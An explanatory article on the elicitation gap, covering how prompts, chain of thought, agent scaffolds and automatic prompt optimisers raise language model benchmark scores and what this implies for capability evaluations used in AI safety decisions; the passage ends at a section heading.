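# Whether better prompts and scaffolds reveal hidden capabilities in language models, and what this means for capability evaluations

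## What the elicitation gap is

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best score a language model can reach on a set of tasks, given good instructions and good supporting software, and the score it gets in the setup its testers started from. A language model is a large network that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these stay the same in both setups. Only the input text and the software that processes the output change.

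The difference matters most for capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, often so that a company or government can decide whether the model is safe to release. When a model fails such a test, the testers need to know whether it lacks the ability or whether they asked badly. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can.

### One question in three setups

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a model questions that take several facts from Wikipedia to answer. They wrote the same worked examples in several formats to show the model what to do. One example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. Answering it requires knowing that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and that the High Plains range in elevation from 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

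A model's prompt is the text it receives, made up of instructions, solved examples and the task itself. In the simplest format, each example is only a question and its answer, and the model must answer a new question immediately, from memory.

A longer format adds a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. In the Colorado example, the reasoning goes from the eastern sector to the High Plains and then to their elevation. The model still has only its memory to draw on, so if it recalls the wrong region, it will give the wrong region's elevation. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers that the model had reached by chain of thought and attributed 56% of them to invented facts or reasoning.

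The remaining format needs a program as well as a prompt. The model writes a thought (here, that it should search for the Colorado orogeny) and then an action in a fixed notation. The program runs the search on Wikipedia, appends the first sentences of the page to the text and calls the model again. Those sentences do not mention an eastern sector, so the model looks up the phrase within the page and finds a mention of the High Plains. It searches for "High Plains" and gets a notice that the name covers two regions. In its next thought, it picks the American one. Another search returns the elevations, and the model submits the answer as its final action.

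This cycle of reasoning, taking one action and reading the result is called the ReAct loop, and it is still the simplest common way to turn a model into an agent. In the ReAct paper's notation, the model chooses its next output from *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions the program can carry out and *L* is the set of all possible text. A thought from *L* doesn't affect the outside world, but it is added to the text the model reads before its next step.

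The program around the model is called a scaffold, though many sources call it a harness and some a wrapper. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed scores from a public leaderboard of AI agents, list what a modern scaffold may handle: a command line, file editing and search tools, memory, summaries of sessions that have grown too long, calls to other models, rounds of self-criticism, and votes among several attempted answers. All of this adds to the text the model reads and writes, so testers set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (word fragments) it may read and write on one task.

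### The gap as a formula

Call one prompt together with one scaffold a configuration, *s*. Write *A*(*s*) for the share of tasks the model solves under it and cost(*s*) for the tokens it uses per task. Let *s*₀ be the default configuration, the one a benchmark or evaluator uses when nobody has tuned anything for the model. For a permitted set *S* of configurations and a token budget *B*, the elicitation gap is

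gap(*S*, *B*) = max { *A*(*s*) : *s* ∈ *S*, cost(*s*) ≤ *B* } − *A*(*s*₀)

The gap is never negative, because the default belongs to *S* and fits the budget. Adding configurations to *S* or raising *B* can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. Since nobody can try every prompt and every program, a measured gap is, apart from luck in the scores, a lower bound on the gap a wider search might find.

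An invented example shows how much the elicitation gap depends on *S* and *B*. A model solves 40 of 100 tasks in the default configuration. It solves 52 with step-by-step prompting, using no more than twice as many tokens as the default, and 61 with tools and retries, using eight times as many as the default.

| What the testers may use | Token budget, as a multiple of the default | Best score | Gap |
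|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Default or step-by-step prompt | 2 | 52 | 12 |
| Any of the three configurations | 2 | 52 | 12 |
| Any of the three configurations | 8 | 61 | 21 |

All of these rows describe one model and one set of tasks, but the same data can produce other gaps. If the benchmark's designers had made step-by-step prompting their default, the largest gap would be 9. If the step-by-step run solved five tasks that the run with tools missed, someone who counted every task solved in at least one run would report 66 and a gap of 26. That gap doesn't fit the formula, because no single configuration reached 66, but readers can't always tell from a published comparison which way the tasks were counted.

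The scores in the ReAct paper follow the same pattern. With plain examples, the default, Google's PaLM-540B answered 28.7% of the multi-step questions correctly. If chain of thought is allowed, the gap is 0.7 points. Allowing the ReAct loop as well doesn't widen it, because the loop on its own scored 27.4%, below the default. A larger scaffold ran the loop first and, if it gave no answer within seven steps, had the model write 21 separate chains of thought and took the most common answer. This scored 35.1%, which widens the gap to 6.4 points. On a second benchmark, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, chain of thought scored slightly below the default, while the ReAct loop gained 3.8 points and the best combination gained 7.5.

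A higher score from a new prompt or scaffold does not show what caused the improvement. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action, on planning tasks such as a text-based game. It traced the method's success to worked examples that closely resembled the task, and detected no benefit from the alternation itself. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, so careful testers measure the best configuration again on tasks they did not use to find it.

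### Why a low score can mislead

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind reasons from capability evaluations. The company identifies the level of ability at which misuse could do severe harm and ties that level to a score on a set of test tasks. If a model scores lower, the company would typically argue that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no protective measures, which the paper calls an "inability" safety case.

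If the danger threshold in the invented example is 50 tasks, the model passes as safe with its default score of 40. A different prompt, which any user could type, raises its score to 52 and puts it over the threshold. Real differences can be larger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores of 33% under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation on a benchmark of software tasks. According to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have in numerous cases elicited abilities that earlier tests had missed, sometimes long after a model's release.

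So a high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. Solving a task without cheating shows that the model can do it, at least with the prompt and scaffold it was given, while failing shows only that it failed with one setup. Whether a good scaffold uncovers an ability or supplies one is a separate dispute, which *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) leaves open. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate models, applies this reasoning about scores to published results. It treats a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the performance as a claim only about their test setup.

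Researchers disagree about whether evaluations can establish upper bounds on ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that they cannot, because testers have no principled way to know that they have found the best elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve, and treats the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question.

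The two positions are closer than they look once *S* and *B* are taken into account. Testers can't establish a bound over every configuration anyone might invent, but they can gather evidence for a bound over what a given group of users could plausibly try, by trying harder than those users would. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, aims its elicitation guidelines (2024) at this kind of target: the abilities that people could probably reach with a plausible amount of further enhancement, including additional training. Most of the difficulty is then in deciding what counts as plausible. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company's own testers.

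### Where the concern comes from

Researchers already knew that prompts mattered, and two papers in 2022 showed how much. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) took the usual prompt of example questions and answers and added the reasoning behind each answer. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given plain examples, but when the examples included reasoning, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and correctly answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, eight examples with reasoning more than tripled PaLM-540B's score, from 17.9% to about 57%.

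Wei and colleagues also tried to find out what caused the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, producing extra text without content, the score stayed near the baseline. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more, and it was tiny or negative on problems that take a single step.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and gave that reasoning back to the model to get a final answer. An OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a commonsense benchmark. Kojima and colleagues took the gains as a hint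 that the models had hidden capabilities. The idea that ordinary tests might miss a great deal comes in large part from results like these.

The paper's result on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, deserves more caution than it usually gets. Adding the step-by-step sentence raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%, an apparent gap of 42 points. But when the paper repeated the comparison with a different closing phrase, "The answer is", the default prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt scored 52.3%. Guessing should get around half of such questions right, so the original default score of 12.7% probably reflects answers in a form the scoring program could not read. The 42-point gap is therefore very weak evidence about reasoning.

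By late 2023 there were dozens of such techniques, each with gains on its own benchmarks. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a knowledge quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a common unit for these gains, training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The conversion has four steps.

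1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its performance *p* without the technique.
2. Measure its performance *p*\* with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need in training to reach *p*\* without the technique.
4. Divide. The ratio *C*′/*C* is the compute-equivalent gain.

In the invented example, suppose that a sister model trained with five times the compute solves 52 tasks in the default configuration. Step-by-step prompting then has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on those tasks, meaning that it improves the result as much as using five times the training compute would.

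Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the technique's gain. Chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's performance on GSM8K more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio is 540/62, or about 9. By the same method, adding worked examples to a prompt gave a gain above 26 on one language benchmark and about 2 on two others. LATS, a scaffold that explores a branching tree of possible actions, let GPT-3.5 outperform a simply prompted GPT-4 on a programming benchmark, a gain above 10. LATS also used roughly 80 times as much computation per problem.

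The main finding of Davidson and colleagues is that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. But many of those techniques retrain the model a little, for instance to use a calculator or a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a narrower category, "inference-time enhancements", for methods that leave the underlying model unchanged, and only the survey's prompting and scaffolding entries clearly belong there. Those entries are few, and Davidson and colleagues found too little data to calculate a gain for two of the three scaffolding techniques in their summary.

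The chain-of-thought figure of 9 is also a rough guide at best, because it changes a lot with the models and tasks used to estimate it. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues estimated it again from a different family of models and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the ratio meaningless. They offer two reasons for the drop. The new benchmarks were mostly less mathematical, and the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than its compute should have made it and easier for a smaller model to match.

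The measure has other weaknesses. When extra training barely improves a score, even a small gain from prompting converts into an enormous ratio. A bare model cannot attempt some tasks, such as those that require running code or browsing the web, so there is no *C*′ to estimate for them. People who publish a technique also tend to choose benchmarks that make it look good. A follow-up analysis, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, also ran into problems with the measure and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. It recommended experiments on how well the techniques combine and direct tests on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities.

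## Whether optimisation reveals an ability or adds one

A better prompt can raise a model's score by removing an obstacle, such as an answer format the model handles badly, or by supplying something the model lacked, such as a method for solving the task. Evaluators can't tell which happened from the size of the gain, but the difference affects what they can conclude. Many users will find a way around an obstacle by accident. A method that the prompt's author had to work out is less worrying, at least until someone publishes it, because users who don't know the method couldn't have written the prompt.

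### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, from performance, how the system behaves when it has to use that capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip in performance but still knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machine learning with examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.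 The puppet shows removed an unrelated requirement, hand control, without teaching the infants about gravity.

Removing an obstacle can also make a failure stronger evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language instead. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing competence than a failure to speak would have been. Capability evaluators reason the same way when a model still fails after they have tried hard to elicit the ability.

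Firestone also warns that giving people and machines the same test is not always fair. Ullman and colleagues had found that people can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses when the piece shrinks below a critical size. The accuracy of image-recognition networks declined gradually instead. The researchers had chosen the pieces to suit human vision, however, and when Funke and colleagues used the networks to select the pieces, the networks' accuracy also collapsed suddenly. By the same reasoning, a prompt that suits one language model may handicap another.

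Researchers can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities when they infer them from its behaviour. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions", argues that people who study language models mostly guard only against overestimating them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of underestimation. A model that can't answer in the format a test requires may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests measuring a model's competence by those probabilities and its performance by its answers to prompts. This works well for grammar, where a researcher can compare the probabilities of two sentences. It is harder to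 see how to apply it to a task like breaking into a computer network, which has no single right completion.

A model might fail a set of addition problems with the usual prompt but solve them with a special one. If the special prompt only asks for digits instead of words, it works like the puppet show. If it contains a complete written procedure for column addition, it is closer to a lesson. Evaluators can use the distinction between performance and competence to see that these cases differ, but it provides no rule for sorting the many prompts in between. Specifying "ideal conditions" doesn't solve this problem, since one could argue that the ideal prompt includes the procedure.

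### A definition of capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model with its weights and architecture and treat everything else, including the prompt and the scaffold, as background conditions. In their view, most machine-learning practitioners take a model to be able to do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions.

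Under that definition, a failure on a bad prompt rightly doesn't show that the model lacks an ability, but the definition also allows prompts that supply the answer. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the user asks, and the user asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct but is no evidence that the model can add. This fixed instruction would fail on sums with other answers, so the reliability requirement excludes it. But Harding and Sharadin count any function that turns a task into an input as a prompting strategy, and a strategy that wrote the correct answer into each prompt would be perfectly reliable.

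They therefore add a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call a model "trying" when its output is best explained this way, without assuming that it has intentions, and they propose a behavioural check for trying.

- The output changes when something relevant to the task changes. If 23 becomes 24, the answer should change.
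- The output stays the same when something irrelevant changes. If "plus" replaces the plus sign, the answer should not change.

The instruction to output 57 fails because the answer stays at 57 when the sum changes. A prompt asking for a random number between 50 and 60 also fails, even if the model happens to produce 57, because rewording the question will probably produce another number. To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would run many tasks under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs where the model wasn't trying, and check whether it succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one set of conditions. They are wary of ability claims based on the few tasks left after most have been discarded.

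On this account, a model that needs a special prompt still has the ability, as long as its answers change correctly with the problem. The account also distinguishes worked examples, which help partly by getting the model to try the intended task rather than another, from chain of thought, which makes the model more likely to succeed once it is trying.

The written procedure for column addition is a harder case. If a model follows it, the answers change with the digits but not with the wording, so the model passes both checks and counts as able to add. That is defensible, since a person who adds by following a recipe is adding. But it means the account can't be used to distinguish a prompt that reveals an ability from one that teaches it. Harding and Sharadin think it appropriate to treat a model and its scaffold as a new model when the scaffold becomes especially complex, but they don't say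 how complex it has to be.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a capability as present only if average performance holds up across many similar prompts and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training. A capability that appears with only one exact phrase would not count as present. This seems too strict for safety evaluations, because someone only has to find the phrase once and can then share it.

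### What writing out the steps adds

Harding and Sharadin leave open why chain of thought makes success more likely. Part of the answer comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If the model must answer immediately, the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence, however long the problem is. If it writes intermediate steps first, it reads each one back in and can build on it.

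In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems idealised transformers can solve as the number of intermediate steps grows with input length, *n*.

| Steps before the answer | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) |
| About log *n* | At most those that a computer can solve with memory of about log *n* |
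| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer that answers at once can't, for example, determine whether a route exists between two towns on a map of one-way roads. A logarithmic number of steps doesn't help, but about *n*² steps are enough. These limits assume that the classes of problems really differ, which is widely believed but unproven. The positive results rest on a proof that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens.

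*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits and adds experiments. One task is to combine a long series of permutations, like working out the final order of cups after many shuffles. Chain of thought greatly improved accuracy, especially in transformers with few layers.

These results concern what transformers could do with the right weights, but training may never find those weights, as *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) points out. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also need slightly non-standard transformers. The upper limits hold for any weights, but they concern inputs of growing length and don't stop a model from solving short problems in one pass.

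For long serial problems, then, a prompt that asks for reasoning adds computation, which lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve in a single pass. The knowledge of which steps to write still comes from the model's weights. A claim that a model can solve such a problem is incomplete unless it states a token budget. The theory also fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that a row of dots in place of the reasoning gave almost no gain, since identical dots can't record how far the calculation has got.

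### Why "some prompt works" is too weak a test

With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program, and the program can come from the prompt. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that there is a single transformer with fixed, finite weights such that

for every computable function *φ* there is a prompt *π* such that, for every input *x*, the transformer reads *π* followed by *x* and works out *φ*(*x*).

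The order of these clauses rules out some trivial solutions. The transformer can't have memorised every function, because there are infinitely many functions and its weights are finite. The prompt can't be a list of answers either, because it has to work for every input, and there may be infinitely many inputs.

The proof works by putting a program in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues devise a simple programming language for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions are to halt, move left or right on a tape, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction depending on whether the current cell holds a 0 or a 1. They translate *φ* into this language and use the result as the prompt. They choose the transformer's weights so that it runs whatever program it reads, recording its progress in the chain of thought. The transformer only runs the program, so everything specific to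 *φ* comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

Qiu and colleagues built their transformer for this purpose, but commercial models can do something similar. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) reduced a universal computer to 2,027 simple rules for replacing symbols and found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. With that prompt, the model can in principle run any program if its output is continually fed back to it on an unlimited tape.

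According to *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), even untrained language models with random weights are computationally universal, although their users need a specially constructed code instead of ordinary language. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that a random network with a single attention layer can approximate any function in a broad class. They use a soft prompt, made of numerical vectors fed directly into the network instead of words. Each vector encodes one sample point of the function, and the network averages the values at the points nearest to the query. A closer approximation needs more sample points and so a longer prompt.

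Ordinary text prompts are less powerful. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers from text prompts of reasonable length. If a prompt is far longer than the answer, the question has little influence on the output, and the model tends to answer different questions identically. These limits don't contradict the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, which concerns a specially built transformer. The paper also proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find it unless P = NP. An unsuccessful search is therefore limited evidence that no good prompt exists.

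If a model had every ability that some prompt could produce, these results would give both Gemini 1.5 Pro and a network of random numbers the ability to compute anything computable. An evaluator would learn nothing about either from such a test. Harding and Sharadin's definition has the same problem, because the answers of a transformer running a program from its prompt do change when the input changes. A trained model differs from a random network in how little the prompt has to contain. It can sort a list when asked in one sentence, while a random network needs the whole sorting method in its prompt. Evaluators therefore have to ask how much of the success came from the prompt or the scaffold.

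### Four tests for a gain

Four tests help to answer that question.

1. **Held-out tasks:** the gain holds on tasks that nobody used during the optimisation.
2. **No supplied solution:** the added text or code does not itself contain the solution.
3. **Equal computation:** the gain survives when the default configuration may use as much computation as the optimised one.
4. **Transfer:** the gain carries over to other kinds of task.

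If a gain disappears on held-out tasks, there is no general improvement to explain. A gain that fails one of the other tests can still be real and matter for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the model already had a general ability.

### Held-out tasks and the best of twenty prompts

Suppose that testers try twenty prompts and that all of them are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%. They score each prompt on its own set of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its random error, is

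√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The highest of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best prompt should score about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%. The chance that at least one prompt scores 70% or more is roughly 40%. When the testers run the winning prompt on fresh tasks, its expected score is 60% again. The apparent gain of nine points was selection bias, the error of picking a result because it was high and then treating it as a fair measurement.

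The bias grows with the number of prompts tried and shrinks with the number of tasks used. The table gives the expected score of the best prompt when every prompt's true accuracy is 60%.

| Prompts tried | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each | 1,600 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 63% | 61% |
| 20 | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| 100 | 72% | 66% | 63% |

In practice, testers usually run all the prompts on the same tasks. A task that is hard with one prompt tends to be hard with the others, so the scores rise and fall together and differ less by chance. If the results of any two prompts on the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected best score with 100 tasks is about 60 + 9.1 × √(1 − *ρ*), or about 66.5% when *ρ* is 0.5. If all the prompts solve exactly the same tasks, the correlation is 1 and they all get the same score.

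Sharing tasks also makes comparisons between prompts depend less on luck. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score, including the default prompt's, so much of the effect cancels out when testers subtract one score from another. But unless the scores are perfectly correlated, some selection bias remains, and the winning prompt still falls back to 60% on fresh tasks.

Twenty prompts is a small search. A program can generate thousands and adjust them to the sample tasks word by word. Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers every text prompt of up to *L* tokens at once. With *N* sample tasks, a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the share of tasks solved in the sample differs from the true share by at most

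(√(8*L* ln(*T* + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/*δ*))) / √*N*

For a 200-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, testers would need about 7.5 million sample tasks to be 95% sure that the error is below five points. Real searches usually do much better than this worst case, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will. Yu and colleagues also show that when a prompt is long compared with the number of sample tasks, it can fit the sample almost perfectly and fail on almost all other tasks. Testing the chosen prompt once on 400 held-out tasks gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, regardless of the prompt's length or how many others the testers tried first.

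### Supplied solutions, extra computation and transfer

Testing on held-out tasks detects a prompt that contains the answers to the sample tasks, but not one that contains a general method, because the method works on new tasks too. The column-addition prompt, for example, would pass this test. To check whether a prompt or scaffold supplies the solution, someone has to read the prompt or code and judge how much of the task it solves. For a scaffold, testers can also replace the model with a much weaker one. If the score barely changes, most of the ability is probably in the code.

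There is no sharp boundary between revealing an ability and adding one. The instruction "Check your answer before submitting it" could apply to almost any task, while a program that searches through every legal move is most of a solution to a puzzle game. In a safety evaluation, it also matters who could supply the help. If a model can describe how to make a poison only when the prompt already includes the recipe, it gives the user very little. If the help is a free program that anyone can download, users have the ability regardless of whether it comes from the model or the program.

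The equal-computation test is whether the design of a prompt or scaffold improves results more than the extra tokens alone would. The best scaffold in the ReAct paper could write 21 chains of thought where the default wrote only an answer, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the design. A fairer baseline would let the default configuration use the same number of tokens, for instance by making repeated attempts and taking a vote among the answers.

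Even then, configurations with equal token counts can differ in how much sequential computation they allow. Merrill and Sabharwal's results concern steps that build on one another, and many separate short answers are not equivalent to one long calculation. A better comparison also lets the baseline use its tokens in sequence. If the gain vanishes in that comparison, the optimised configuration is still useful to anyone who can pay for it, but in terms of the elicitation gap, the improvement comes from the larger budget *B* and not from the wider choice of configurations *S*.

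Testing a scaffold on other tasks helps to show whether it removes an obstacle or adds knowledge about a particular task. A scaffold that stops a model from giving up too early should help on many long tasks, while a scaffold with a map of one game's world should help only in that game. Some scaffolds work in one game and fail in another, and in some experiments where software designed the scaffold, the gains did not carry over to unseen games. Testing only on held-out tasks from the same game would have missed these failures.

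Failure to transfer is the weakest of these reasons to discount a gain, because an ability can be real but narrow. A person who plays chess well may be bad at bridge. An evaluator worried about one attack on one kind of computer system doesn't need the optimised prompt to work anywhere else.

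## Controlled experiments on prompts

Researchers can measure the effect of a prompt by keeping the model, the tasks and the scoring fixed and changing only the text the model receives. Several groups have done this with automatic prompt optimisers, and their results differ. Some optimised prompts raise a benchmark score by ten points or more, while others leave it unchanged or lower it. Much of the difference seems to depend on how good the default prompt was and whether the model already reasons before it answers.

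### How the optimisers work

A prompt optimiser is a program that starts with a prompt, some sample tasks and a way to score answers. It uses some of the tasks (the training set) to generate new prompts and others (the validation set) to choose among them. Researchers then score the chosen prompt on held-out tasks to avoid selection bias. Most of the compute goes to rollouts, each of which is a scored run of the model on a single task.

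Bootstrapped few-shot with random search, or BFRS, keeps the instructions as they are and adds worked examples. It first runs the model on training tasks and saves the answers that score well, including any reasoning. Then it draws a few of these at random, puts them in the prompt and scores the result on the validation set. After a fixed number of draws, it returns the best prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) used up to three examples at a time and 16 draws. Since the examples are the model's own correct answers, they can't show it how to solve a kind of problem it never solves by itself.

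MIPROv2 searches for instructions and examples together. It collects examples in the same way, and a language model writes candidate instructions from a summary of the dataset, a description of the program that will use the prompt, some examples and the results of earlier attempts. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples would make 100 combinations, and testing them all would take a lot of compute, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian search. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict each combination's score, tests a promising combination and updates its predictions. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced the first version of the method in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. With Llama3-8B, it beat their baselines on five of seven programs, by as much as 13%.

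*TextGrad* (2024) adapts backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks by working backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. TextGrad works backwards through pieces of text instead. A critic model comments on the final answer, then writes feedback on each piece of text that fed into it, based on how the system used that text and on the comments so far. When the feedback reaches the prompt, a model rewrites the prompt. The name TextGrad likens this feedback to a gradient, but following it is not guaranteed to improve the score. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, therefore kept a rewritten prompt only if it scored higher on validation tasks.

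### One prompt through a round of optimisation

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also learns from written feedback, but it keeps a pool of prompts instead of improving a single one. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested it on HotpotQA, the set of multi-step Wikipedia questions that Yao and colleagues used for ReAct. The system in the GEPA tests searches with the original question, summarises what it finds and writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

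Suppose the question asks for the population of the Madeira archipelago, and the first search finds a page about only one small parish. The details here are invented, but a round of GEPA would go like this:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and runs the system on a few training questions.
2. It saves what each part of the system wrote, the scores and any comments from the scoring program. In the Madeira case, the second query just repeats the question, the search returns the same pages, and the scoring program reports that a necessary page is missing.
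3. A language model reads the prompt and this record, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. The new prompt says to search for the missing information and not to rephrase the question.
4. GEPA runs the system on the same questions with the new prompt. If the score doesn't rise, it discards the new prompt.
5. If the score does rise, GEPA tests the new prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

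After many such rounds, Agrawal and colleagues had a prompt of several hundred words for GPT-4.1 Mini. It includes a note that the first search has already happened, a warning against "merely paraphrasing the original question" and advice to search for the wider region when the summary covers only a parish. With optimised prompts throughout the system, the model answered 69% of held-out questions correctly, up from 38%.

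The starting prompt probably explains much of this 31-point gain. It doesn't mention that a search has already been done or that the new query should find what is still missing. A person given only that sentence might well repeat the question too. The optimised prompt contains general advice about searching and no answers to the held-out questions, so most of the gain seems to come from removing an obstacle.

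GEPA also has an unusual way of choosing which prompt to revise next. Suppose that three prompts have these results on four validation tasks.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | failed |
| B | failed | failed | failed | solved |
| C | solved | solved | failed | failed |

Prompt C never does better than A and does worse on task 3, so GEPA excludes it. A is the best remaining prompt on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. An optimiser that always revised the prompt with the highest total score would never return to B, even though B may contain the only advice that solves task 4. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top prompt.

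### How much of the gain needs a complicated optimiser

The prompt optimizer GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%, while two other optimizers, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, raised it to 58.7% and 59.1%. The optimizers also lowered some scores on individual benchmarks. On AIME, a mathematics competition, TextGrad lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 49.3% to 46.7%, and MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's from 27.3% to 20.0%. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, a variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9% to 28.2%.

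In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) compared GEPA with a much simpler search. A language model writes a prompt from a few random training examples, and the program scores it on validation tasks and keeps the best prompt so far. The search never uses feedback on what went wrong. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it matched GEPA's average over the same six benchmarks while using 55% fewer rollouts, although GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA and also did better on one of the mathematics benchmarks. The comparison rests on a single run, and Chen gave the simple search a much larger budget on one benchmark after it had done badly with a smaller one.

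Chen also found that merging prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench by more than nine points, so that loss is probably not due to chance. The baselines were harder to reproduce. With no optimisation, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3% on AIME in Chen's runs but 27.3% in Agrawal and colleagues' runs. This 20-point difference is larger than GEPA's gain on that benchmark in either paper. Readers therefore can't compare gains across papers without also comparing the default configurations.

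### Six models on seven benchmarks

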